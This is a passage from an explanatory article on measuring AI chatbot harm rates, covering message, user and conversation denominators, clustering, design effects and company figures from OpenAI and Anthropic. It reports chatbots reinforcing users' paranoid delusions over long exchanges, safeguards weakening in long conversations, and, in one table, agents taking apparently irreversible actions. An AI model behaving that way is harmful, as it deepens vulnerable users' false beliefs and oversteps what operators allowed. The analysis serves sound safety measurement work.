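
The message rate divided by the user rate equals harmful messages per affected user divided by messages per user. This ratio was 1 ÷ 10 in month 1 and 1 ÷ 40 in month 2, so the message rate fell from a tenth of the user rate to a fortieth only because people used the service more.

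Outsiders can also use the identity to work out a number that a company has not published. OpenAI has published the percentages of both users and messages with signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations. A reader who also knows the average number of messages per user can estimate how many flagged messages the average flagged user had, provided that both percentages use the same definition of a flag.

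### From a message rate to a person's risk

A message rate also gives a rough estimate of one person's chance of ever receiving a harmful reply. If each message has probability p of being harmful, the chance that one message is harmless is 1 − p. If messages are independent, the chance that n messages are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful message is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 per 100,000, the chance is about 0.1% over 20 messages and 4.9% over 1,000. It passes 50% at about 13,900 messages.

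Twenty messages is a realistic number for one week, since the totals in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* imply about 22 messages per weekly ChatGPT user in 2025. At that pace, a person would reach 1,000 messages in a little under a year. The same per-message rate therefore implies a risk of about one in 1,000 over a week of use and about one in 20 over a year.

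For small risks, multiplying p by n gives nearly the same answer, 0.1% for 20 messages and 5% for 1,000. The user rate is also never higher than np when n is the average number of messages per user, because there can't be more affected users than harmful messages.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every message, which is doubtful. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give a reply that violates the safeguards. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models had stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem. Where it remains, 5 per 100,000 averages a lower risk in short chats and a higher one in long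 chats. The formula then overstates the risk for someone who asks a few quick questions and may understate it for someone who talks to the chatbot for hours at a time.

### Clustering

Messages are not independent either. Some people talk about dangerous subjects much more than others, and a conversation that has gone wrong once may well go wrong again.

Phang and colleagues found that emotional use of ChatGPT was heavily concentrated in a minority of users. They studied about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode, using detectors for things like pet names and requests for support, and calculated the share of each person's conversations that triggered each detector. For most detectors, the majority of users triggered them rarely, for example in less than 1% of conversations. The top tenth of users triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Pet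 names and requests for support are not harms in themselves, so the study is only indirect evidence about harmful replies.

Two invented cases show how clustering affects the user rate. In both, 100,000 people use a service equally often and the message rate is 5 per 100,000 messages. In the first, everyone faces the same risk. In the second, 1% of users face a risk of 500 per 100,000 on each message and everyone else faces none.

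| | Even risk | Risk confined to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages after 20 messages each | 100 | 100 |
| Affected users | 100 | 95 |
| Harmful messages after 1,000 messages each | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Affected users | 4,877 | 993 |
| Harmful messages per affected user | 1.03 | 5.0 |

After 1,000 messages each, 4.9% of users would have received at least one harmful reply if all users faced the same risk. When the risk is clustered, the share falls to 1.0%, but each affected user receives five harmful replies on average. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ therefore overstates how many people receive harmful replies when risk varies between users, and understates how many each of them receives.

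Whether clustering makes things better or worse depends on the harm. Five rude remarks to one person may be no worse than one each to five people, but five replies encouraging one person's delusion are probably much worse than one each to five people. A user rate counts a person who received one such reply the same as a person who received fifty, so reports should also give the number of harmful messages per affected user.

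### Weeks and years

The length of the period covered can change a user rate a lot, but it has little effect on a message rate. If a message rate is 5 per 100,000 in every week of the year, it is also 5 per 100,000 for the whole year.

Suppose two services each have the same 100,000 users every week, and on each service 100 users receive a harmful reply each week. Both have a weekly user rate of 0.1%. If the same 100 people are affected every week on the first service, its yearly rate is also 0.1%. If a different 100 are affected each week on the second, 5,200 people are affected over the year and its yearly rate is 5.2%.

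The denominator also depends on the time period. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) notes that not everyone uses a product every week, and that active users are more likely to appear in any two given weeks. A week's users therefore include a larger share of regular users than a year's users do.

User turnover can even push the yearly rate below the weekly one. Suppose 90,000 of each week's users are regulars and the other 10,000 are newcomers who never return. Over 52 weeks, 610,000 different people use the service. If the same 100 regulars receive harmful replies every week, the weekly rate is 0.1% but the yearly rate is only 0.016%. A company that switched from counting weekly users to counting yearly users could report a sixfold improvement without changing the service. If a different 100 regulars were affected each week, the same switch would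 raise the rate to 0.85%.

Converting a weekly rate to a yearly one requires data that links each person's use from week to week. Multiplying by 52 gives the right answer only if the same people use the service all year and nobody is affected in more than one week.

### False precision

Clustering also makes a rate look more certain than it is. Suppose a developer labels a million messages, 20 from each of 50,000 users, and finds 50 harmful ones. If the messages were independent, the 95% range for the true rate would be about 3.6 to 6.4 per 100,000. But most of the 50 may come from a few conversations, and a different set of users might have produced 30 or 80.

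Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, credits to Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of messages each user contributes to the sample, and ρ (rho) measures how alike one user's messages are. Deng and colleagues define ρ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between users. It is 0 if users do not differ and 1 if all of a user's messages have the same label. For a rare harm, ρ is roughly the chance that another reply to the same user is harmful, given that one was.

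With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the million messages carry as much information as about 345,000 independent ones. The 95% range becomes about 1.7 times as wide (the square root of 2.9), running from about 2.6 to 7.4 per 100,000. A fall from 8 to 5 per 100,000 between two such samples would look like a real improvement if the messages were independent, but with a design effect of 2.9, chance could easily explain it.

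Even a small ρ matters when users contribute many messages. In the example where 1% of users account for all the risk, ρ is only about 0.005. The design effect is about 1.1 with 20 messages per user but nearly 6 with 1,000.

The design effect depends as much on how the developer draws the sample as on how users behave, a point that *GYROval* takes from work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues. If a developer picks a million messages at random from the billions that ChatGPT handles in a week, most people in the sample will appear only once, so m is close to 1 and the design effect almost disappears. The problem is serious when the developer labels everything from a chosen set of users, or gives a new model to a random half of users and compares message rates. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that in the second kind of study, treating each user's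 observations as independent underestimates the variance.

The formula for the design effect assumes that every user contributes the same number of messages, which Deng and colleagues call unrealistic. One of the two usual fixes is to resample whole users. The analyst randomly draws as many users as the sample contains, with replacement, and keeps all the messages of each user drawn. The analyst then recalculates the rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters.

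The other repair is the delta method, which gives the answer from a formula. For each user i, the analyst needs only Sᵢ, the number of harmful messages, and Nᵢ, the number of all messages. The message rate r is the average of S divided by the average of N. For K users, its variance is approximately

Var(r) ≈ (σ²ₛ − 2rσₛₙ + r²σ²ₙ) ÷ (K × N̄²)

where σ²ₛ and σ²ₙ are the variances of S and N across users, σₛₙ is their covariance, and N̄ is the average number of messages per user. The expression in the first brackets is the variance of Sᵢ − rNᵢ, the gap between a user's harmful messages and the number expected from that user's amount of use. The formula therefore allows for heavy and light users as well as for clustering.

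Deng and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 1,000 clusters of different sizes, which they generated 1,000 times. Across those runs, the estimated rate had a standard error of 0.00895. Treating every observation as independent gave 0.00522, which is about 40% too small, while the delta method gave 0.00908. A mixed effect model got the uncertainty about right but estimated the rate at 0.547 instead of the true 0.667, because it weighted all clusters equally and the large clusters had higher rates. A developer who averages each user's own harm rate is describing the typical user. If heavy users have higher harm rates than light ones, that average will likewise be lower than the pooled rate, which describes the typical message.

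The delta method is popular in online experiments because it is quick to compute. Some teams prefer a bucketed jackknife. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) uses one because it works for any metric without needing a new formula for each.

The correction for clustering can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to results from Anthropic's models on tests where several questions concern the same passage or translate the same problem. On the reading test DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only about 10%. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. For a safety rate, this would mean reporting the number of users in the sample as well as the number of messages.

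These corrections need many users. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard intervals can fail on small samples even after an adjustment for clustering. It finds that a Bayesian model that includes the clusters does better. Estimates of a rare harm can be unreliable even in a huge sample. If all 50 harmful messages in a sample of 50,000 users came from six people, the estimate would still depend on those six after resampling by user.

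### Harm that no single message shows

The user and conversation rates so far have all started from labels on single messages, which miss some harms entirely. For example, over 60 replies, a chatbot might gradually come to agree with a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him. A grader that reads one reply at a time might find each one sympathetic and acceptable. The message rate would then be zero, and so would the conversation rate if a conversation counts as harmful only when one of its messages does.

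In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that much of the mental health risk from chatbots builds up over the course of conversations. Clinicians describe a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A person can also deteriorate without any overtly unsafe reply, through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. The article cites the case of a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. In a rate per message, such a case adds many messages to the denominator but only the replies that a grader flags to the numerator.

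They propose making the dialogue, rather than the single turn, the basic unit of evaluation in mental health. Evaluators would read the whole exchange and report how it develops, for instance whether the chatbot repairs contradictions and how the user's certainty shifts. They also suggest counting the turns before the first high-risk cue, much as medical researchers measure the time until a relapse. The agent survey recommends a similar statistic, the number of steps before an agent's first violation. Both counts distinguish a system that fails at once from one that gradually becomes unsafe, which a yes-or-no label for the whole conversation would not.

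Psychosis-bench, a test that Morrin and colleagues describe, follows this approach on a small scale. Each scenario has 12 turns, and a language model scores each reply from 0 (grounds the user in reality) to 2 (amplifies the delusion). Newer multi-turn tests tend to use only five turns. Harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges, so Morrin and colleagues want researchers to check short tests against much longer conversations.

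Their case for changing the unit is persuasive for slow harms, but they offer only an argument and a research agenda, with no new data on how common these harms are. They also accept that checks on single replies remain essential for acute hazards. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in its first reply, evaluators don't need to study the rest of the dialogue.

Even a whole conversation can be too small a unit. Phang and colleagues caution that harm from repeated use may not occur within any one conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that seem harmless until read together with an earlier chat. OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. OpenAI reports that in tests built around such cases, safe responses improved by 39%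 for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. A grader would need the same access to a person's earlier conversations to count these failures.

Even a grader who reads many transcripts can misjudge a user's risk. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They recommend asking users after a conversation about their certainty and their urge to continue, and linking donated transcripts to health records such as hospital admissions. The unit would then be a person, and the numerator would be the number of people whose health changed, regardless of what a grader saw in the text.

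## Company figures counted by user, conversation and message

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. For each kind of distress, it gave the percentage of weekly users who showed signs of it and the percentage of messages that contained them. These figures measure how often users appear to be in a risky state, not how often the model responds badly. Gizmodo converted the percentages into weekly totals, using 800 million users and 18 billion messages.

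| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 5.4 million |

The user percentages are three to seven times the message percentages. Suicidal intent and emotional attachment are equally common in the second column, but suicidal intent is considerably more common in the third.

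### Flagged messages per flagged user

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives about 3.2 flagged messages for each person flagged for psychosis or mania, 7.5 for suicide and 4.5 for attachment. The average user sent about 22 messages of all kinds in the week.

The two totals behind these numbers come from different months, however. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the figure of more than 800 million weekly users in early October, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). The 18 billion messages come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists that covers consumer plans but not business and education accounts. They date from July, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, which gives about 26 messages per user. In the same study, daily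 messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million a year later. October's total was therefore probably above 18 billion, and 22 messages per user is probably too low.

Rounding matters more than the choice of month. OpenAI's 0.01% could mean anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, and its 0.07% anything from 0.065% to 0.075%.

| Sign of distress | Flagged messages per flagged user, at 22.5 messages each | At 25.7 messages each | Range that rounding allows, at 22.5 |
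|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 to 5.2 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 7.5 | 8.6 | 6.5 to 8.5 |
| Emotional attachment | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 to 5.4 |

The psychosis figure could be off by half in either direction, and its range overlaps with the range for attachment, so nobody can tell from these data which group sends more flagged messages per person. One more decimal place in OpenAI's figures would remove most of this uncertainty.

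The suicide figure has a worse problem, because OpenAI uses a much broader test for messages than for users. It counts a user if a conversation contains *explicit* signs of possible suicidal *planning or intent*, but it counts a message if it contains explicit *or implicit* signs of suicidal *ideation* or intent. Some of the 9 million messages must therefore come from people outside the 1.2 million, so 7.5 messages per person is too high. If everyone who met the broader test sent four such messages a week, they would number 2.25 million, or 0.28% of users.

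Still, the figures give some evidence that the flags cluster among certain users. If the 1.8 million psychosis flags had fallen on messages at random, almost every one would have landed on a different person, and about 1.8 million people would have been flagged. OpenAI's estimate is 560,000. The flags are therefore unlikely to be mostly random errors by the detector, provided that OpenAI used the same test for users as for messages. They could still be wrong, because a novelist working on a paranoid character could set off the detector many times in one evening.

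OpenAI acknowledges that its detectors make such errors, which matter a great deal for a sign that appears in only one message in 10,000.

### "Extremely rare" and a million people a week

OpenAI describes conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". In a Platformer column published the same week, *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, the journalist Casey Newton replied that the numbers may look low as percentages but are "disturbingly large in absolute terms".

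OpenAI uses the phrase when discussing measurement, where it is fair. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten with signs of psychosis or mania, too few to show whether a new model handles them better, so OpenAI also tests its models on sets of difficult conversations. It warns that small differences in method can change the reported numbers a lot.

Newton's reading is the right one for planning how to help people, such as through a service that connects suicidal users with counsellors. Counting people also makes 0.15% seem less rare. If 1,000 pupils at a secondary school used ChatGPT and were typical users, one or two would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

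Neither reading shows how much of this distress ChatGPT causes. Many of these people would be in crisis even if they didn't use it. Platformer cites an estimate from the National Alliance on Mental Illness that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is far above 0.15%, but it covers a year instead of a week, thoughts instead of planning or intent, and survey answers instead of chatbot messages. The gap therefore can't show that ChatGPT users are healthier than other people or that the detector misses most cases, although either might be true.

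### Press reports that changed the unit

OpenAI gave its suicide figures in a sentence that mentions three units: 0.15% of weekly *users* have *conversations* with explicit signs of planning or intent, and 0.05% of *messages* contain explicit or implicit signs. OpenAI gave no percentage of conversations, but some journalists reported one.

heise online's *ChatGPT*, an article on a German technology news site, attributes 0.15% of weekly conversations to suicide and self-harm. It then multiplies 0.15% by 800 million users and calls the result 1.2 million conversations. The multiplication gives people. In the ShareChat dataset, ChatGPT conversations average 5.28 user messages. If that held for all of ChatGPT, 18 billion messages would make about 3.4 billion conversations, and 0.15% of those would be about 5 million. The mistake in the unit and the mistake in the multiplication cancel out, so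 the 1.2 million is right for people but the sentence around it is wrong.

Digit.fyi gets the user figure right but reports the 0.05% of messages as 0.05% of conversations. The share of conversations could be higher, because one flagged message is enough for a conversation to count, or lower, if most of the flagged messages come from a few very long conversations.

Gizmodo distinguishes users from messages but treats the two suicide definitions as one. It also adds up the three groups of users to get nearly three million people. OpenAI notes in a footnote that some users show more than one kind of risk, so the sum counts some people more than once. The number of different people is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

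A company can prevent most of these errors by publishing a small table with the unit, definition, period and count for each figure. OpenAI put its numbers within long sentences, and readers had to look up the user and message totals elsewhere.

### The 65–80% fall in bad replies

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut bad replies about mental health by 65%. It estimates the same fall for suicide and self-harm, and a fall of about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI compared the update in real traffic with the version of GPT-5 it released on 15 August 2025. Because these are conditional rates, growth in harmless use can't dilute them.

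The company's results on difficult test conversations look quite different, though they concern the same subjects and two versions of the same model.

| Subject | Fall in non-compliant replies, real traffic | Non-compliant on hard tests, previous GPT-5 | Non-compliant on hard tests, updated GPT-5 | Fall on hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% | 8% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% | 9% | 61% |
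| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% | 3% | 94% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the 27% in the first row applies only to hard cases. heise online treats it as a description of real use, reporting that GPT-5 had responded well in only 27% of the conversations in which users showed signs of psychosis or mania. The share in real use was presumably much higher, but OpenAI did not publish it.

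Without that starting point, readers can't work out how common bad replies still are. A fall of 65% could take the share of bad replies from 30% to 10.5%, or from 3% to about 1%. heise online infers that more than 20% of replies still fail, apparently by subtracting 80% from 100%. But that subtraction gives the share of the old failures that remain, not the share of all replies that fail. If 5% of replies had been bad before, 1% to 1.75% would be bad afterwards.

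Experts don't always agree on which replies are bad. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 replies from different models. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from a newer model than from GPT-4o, but any two of them agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

A conditional rate can also fall because the detector changed, even if the model did not. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the risky conversations. Suppose a detector finds 1,000 conversations about suicide, and the model replies badly in 100 of them, or 10%. The developer then makes the detector more sensitive, and it picks up another 1,000 conversations that only mention suicide, for example in questions about a film. The model answers all of these well, which dilutes the rate to 5%. To rule out this effect, a developer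 has to run the same detector over traffic from before and after a model update.

Growth in the number of risky conversations can also cancel out the improvement. If the rate of bad replies falls by 65%, their number returns to its old level once risky conversations have grown by a factor of about 2.9 (1 ÷ 0.35). If the rate falls by 80%, the factor is 5. ChatGPT's daily messages grew almost sixfold in the year to June 2025, so growth on this scale is possible over a year or two.

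The number of bad replies probably fell along with the rate, at least over the two months that OpenAI measured. Weekly users rose by about 14% between July and October. If risky conversations rose by the same proportion, the number of bad replies still fell by about 60%.

Newton hoped that OpenAI would publish new figures in six months or a year, showing whether model changes had made these harms less common. New figures would be useful, but the share of users in distress is a poor test of the model. It could rise because ChatGPT had made more people unwell, or because people in crisis had found it helpful and come back. Working out how many bad replies people receive requires both the conditional rate and the number of risky conversations.

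### Heavy users in the OpenAI–MIT study

OpenAI's October percentages are averages over hundreds of millions of people. The best company data on how unevenly emotional use is spread come from a study that Phang and colleagues carried out at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in late 2024. They looked for emotional cues in conversations, such as ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name, and compared two groups of users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode.

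The first group were "power users". Each day the team identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, added any who weren't already in the group, and followed them for the rest of the study. The second group, the control users, were a random sample of everyone who used the voice mode.

Power users' conversations triggered every detector more often than control users' did, and triggered some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. These rates are per conversation, and power users also have many more conversations, so the difference per user is larger. If one person has ten times as many conversations as another, and twice the share of them contain a cue, that person has twenty times as many conversations with cues.

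Even among power users, cues were concentrated in the top tenth, so an overall rate for power users would still describe few of them well. The researchers ranked users separately for each cue, so the people in that top tenth also differ between detectors.

In a survey that drew 4,076 responses, by contrast, the two groups gave broadly similar answers, with power users only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. Because people chose whether to answer, the survey may have missed those with the most unusual habits. A developer that relied on it would have seen a much smaller difference between the groups than in the logs.

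The researchers also followed power users over time. For most people with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with cues stayed level or fell gradually, but for a small group it rose steadily. The researchers could not tell whether the model or something in the person's life had caused the rise.

To better identify causes, the team ran a randomised trial. They recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts, and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. Only 981 people, or 39%, completed the study.

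Use was uneven in the trial too. Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes, and a few used it for far longer. Those in the top deciles by time spent socialised less with other people by the end and became more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Their conversations also contained more emotional cues. But the researchers had not assigned people to heavy use, so this part of the trial can't show whether the heavy use or these differences came first. People who were lonelier at the start also tended to show more emotional cues.

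In a set of 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most detectors fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the separate trial, which randomly assigned people to text or voice, the detectors for ChatGPT's own messages fired more often in text than with either voice. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, though the trial's assigned topics may also have contributed. Either way, a company's rate of emotional cues could rise simply because more of its users had switched to voice.

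### ShareChat by turn and by conversation

Outsiders can't access ChatGPT's own logs, but some users publish their conversations. *ShareChat* collects 142,808 published conversations from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the search-based chatbot Perplexity. It runs two toxicity detectors over them and reports the results both by turn and by conversation, so readers can see how changing the unit affects the results on the same data.

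The table shows toxic language by *users*, according to OpenAI's detector. The second column gives the average number of exchanges, each a user's message and a reply.

| Platform | Exchanges per conversation | Toxic user turns | Conversations with a toxic user turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 3.69 | 4.0% | 7.1% |
| Gemini | 4.92 | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| ChatGPT | 5.28 | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Claude | 4.49 | 2.7% | 6.1% |
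| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| All | 4.62 | 2.9% | 6.8% |

Grok has the highest share of user turns that are toxic, but only the third-highest share of conversations that contain a toxic user turn, below ChatGPT. This is because ChatGPT conversations are longer, so each one has more chances to include a toxic turn. Toxic turns cluster to a similar degree on both platforms, with about two in each conversation that has any. On Perplexity, where most conversations are a single question and answer, the two rates are almost the same.

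Clustering is clearer in the chatbots' replies. Across all platforms, OpenAI's detector flags 3.2% of replies and finds at least one toxic reply in 5.8% of conversations, which works out at about 2.5 toxic replies per affected conversation. The other detector, Detoxify, finds half as many toxic replies but almost the same number per affected conversation.

Claude's results are unusual because Detoxify flags a larger share of its replies (6.4%) than of its conversations (4.8%). Its reply rate is the highest of the five chatbots, but its conversation rate is below Grok's 5.2%. A conversation rate can be lower than a reply rate only if the toxic replies are concentrated in a few long conversations, and the affected Claude conversations contain about six toxic replies each. The dataset has only 946 Claude conversations, so the result depends on a few dozen of them. OpenAI's detector also flags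 less than half as many Claude replies, at 3.1%. The data show how a small number of conversations can raise a rate per message, but they don't establish that Claude is the most toxic chatbot.

Perplexity's position is stable across both levels of analysis, and it is lowest on nearly every measure, but the order of the other four platforms is not stable. The researchers conclude more broadly that the differences between platforms are stable because they appear at both levels.

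On every platform in ShareChat, toxicity in users' messages correlated with toxicity in the replies, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.66. Some of the apparent difference between models is therefore a difference between their users. People also choose which conversations to share, and collection dates differ by platform. In WildChat, an older collection of chats recorded with users' consent, the same kind of detector flagged 6.05% of user turns, about twice the rate in ShareChat.

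### Figures from 2026

ChatGPT had more than a billion users by August 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news summary of an OpenAI report. At the 0.15% rate OpenAI published in October 2025, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the summary does not say whether the billion is a weekly figure, and the rate may have changed.

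OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people also use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it. This tends to widen the gap between user rates and message rates. If the 800 million users of October 2025 had sent 24 billion messages a week instead of 18 billion, with the same 9 million messages showing signs of suicidal thinking, the message rate would have been under 0.04% instead of 0.05%. IT之家 reports that messages involving images and other media had reached 7.8% of the total, after OpenAI released a new image generator in April. Few of those messages are likely to be about suicide, so they lower the message rate too.

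Developers published several other rates in 2026, for people and for agents, and hardly any two share a denominator.

| What the developer counted | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Harassing replies from GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | About 8.6 per 100,000 | Conversation turns |
| Serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent (OpenAI) | 0.063% | Coding tasks from employees, rerun in simulation |
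| Apparently irreversible actions by customers' agents (Anthropic) | About 0.8% | Tool calls |
| Teenagers who chat for more than three hours without a break (OpenAI) | Under 2% | Teenage users |
| Teenagers who stop soon after a reminder to take a break (OpenAI) | Nearly half | Teenagers' conversations in which a reminder appeared |
| Teenagers who use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity (OpenAI) | Nearly 9 in 10 | Teenagers on ChatGPT in a single week |

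The two agent figures can't be compared even roughly, because one counts misbehaviour by task and the other counts mostly harmless actions by step.

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), which uses the figure to argue that teenagers should have access to AI. Counting by user and week makes any common activity look nearly universal. A teenager who asks one homework question on Monday and spends the rest of the week talking to ChatGPT as a companion counts among the 9 in 10. The share of teenagers' messages that are about learning would be a better guide to what they mainly use ChatGPT for, and that share could be much lower.

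The two figures on long sessions come from OpenAI's first report on teenage users, published in October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports the 2% and gives the average in its headline. The average can be under 15 minutes even if a small group uses ChatGPT for hours, and 2% of every million teenagers is 20,000.

The reminder figure is harder to interpret. In nearly half of the conversations with a reminder, the teenager paused or left within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that its measures work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, but many of these conversations might have ended then anyway. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random share of long conversations and comparing how many stop in the same five minutes.

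On the day of OpenAI's report, the American non-profit Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Its staff set up more than ten teenage accounts and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. 凤凰网 reports that none of the accounts produced a timely alert, and that parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to work.

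The result is a conditional rate with a tiny denominator. If there were 12 accounts and all were a fair test, a system that sends timely alerts in about one case in five could still have sent none. OpenAI could give a much firmer answer from its own records by publishing the share of linked teenage accounts with a serious conversation about self-harm for which parents received an alert, and how long the alerts took.

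## Conversation logs broken down by kind of use

OpenAI's figures on distress average over all uses of ChatGPT, so they can't show whether a change came from the model or from the traffic mix. To separate the two, researchers have to calculate a rate for each conversation topic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

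### How the Claude study counted

The study is about disempowerment, which here means that a person ends up with false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's real values are, so the team mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, in three forms:

- Reality distortion, as when Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
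- Value judgement distortion, as when a user relies on Claude to decide who is right and who is wrong.
- Action distortion, as when a user lets Claude make personal decisions or script messages to a partner.

In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were targeting them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges, sometimes more, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED".

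Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations that were barely related to the subject, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each form of harm in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

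| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 | 5,000 |

Severe potential for the other two forms was rarer than for reality distortion, but still above one in 10,000 conversations.

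The study gives a 95% range of 0.045% to 0.052% for actual reality distortion. A sample of 1.5 million would produce a range about that wide, which implies that the conversations Haiku removed are still in the denominator and count as harmless. In a validation test, Haiku kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating. If it also removed a tenth of the severe reality distortion cases, their true rate would be about 0.084%.

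Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, a fairly loose standard for a rate that depends on the line between moderate and severe. The team's closer analysis of reality distortion used 7,200 moderate or severe conversations. If the sample contained no other moderate or severe cases, about 6,060 were moderate, and wrongly rating 5% of those as severe would account for more than a quarter of the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as high-precision estimates.

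They also convert the rates into counts. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. They call 100 million conservative, since ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the company had 1.2 billion by the end of September 2026. But the conversion assumes that the chatbot has the same traffic mix as Claude.ai, which has an unusual amount of coding.

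### Rates by topic, and what more coding would do

Disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. The rates below count conversations with moderate *or* severe potential of *any* of the three forms, so they are much higher than the 0.076% figure and can't be compared with it.

| Topic | Conversations with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
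| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Under 1% |

Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many programmers use Claude.ai.

Suppose the number of software conversations doubled and everything else stayed the same. The sample would grow from 1.5 million conversations to 2.1 million. The rate of severe reality distortion would fall by 29%, from 0.076% to about 0.054%, even though there would still be 1,140 severe cases.

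This calculation assumes for simplicity that software conversations never have severe potential for reality distortion. If 0.01% of them did, 60 of the 1,140 cases would involve software, and doubling the software traffic would add another 60. The rate would then fall by 25%, to 0.057%. This drop is slightly smaller than the one calculated with no software cases, but it would still look like a real improvement on a chart.

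Conversely, if every programmer left Claude.ai for a separate coding product, 900,000 conversations would remain, and the rate would rise to 0.127%. Anthropic would appear to have a worse chatbot, although the remaining users would be getting the same replies as before.

### The trend in rated conversations

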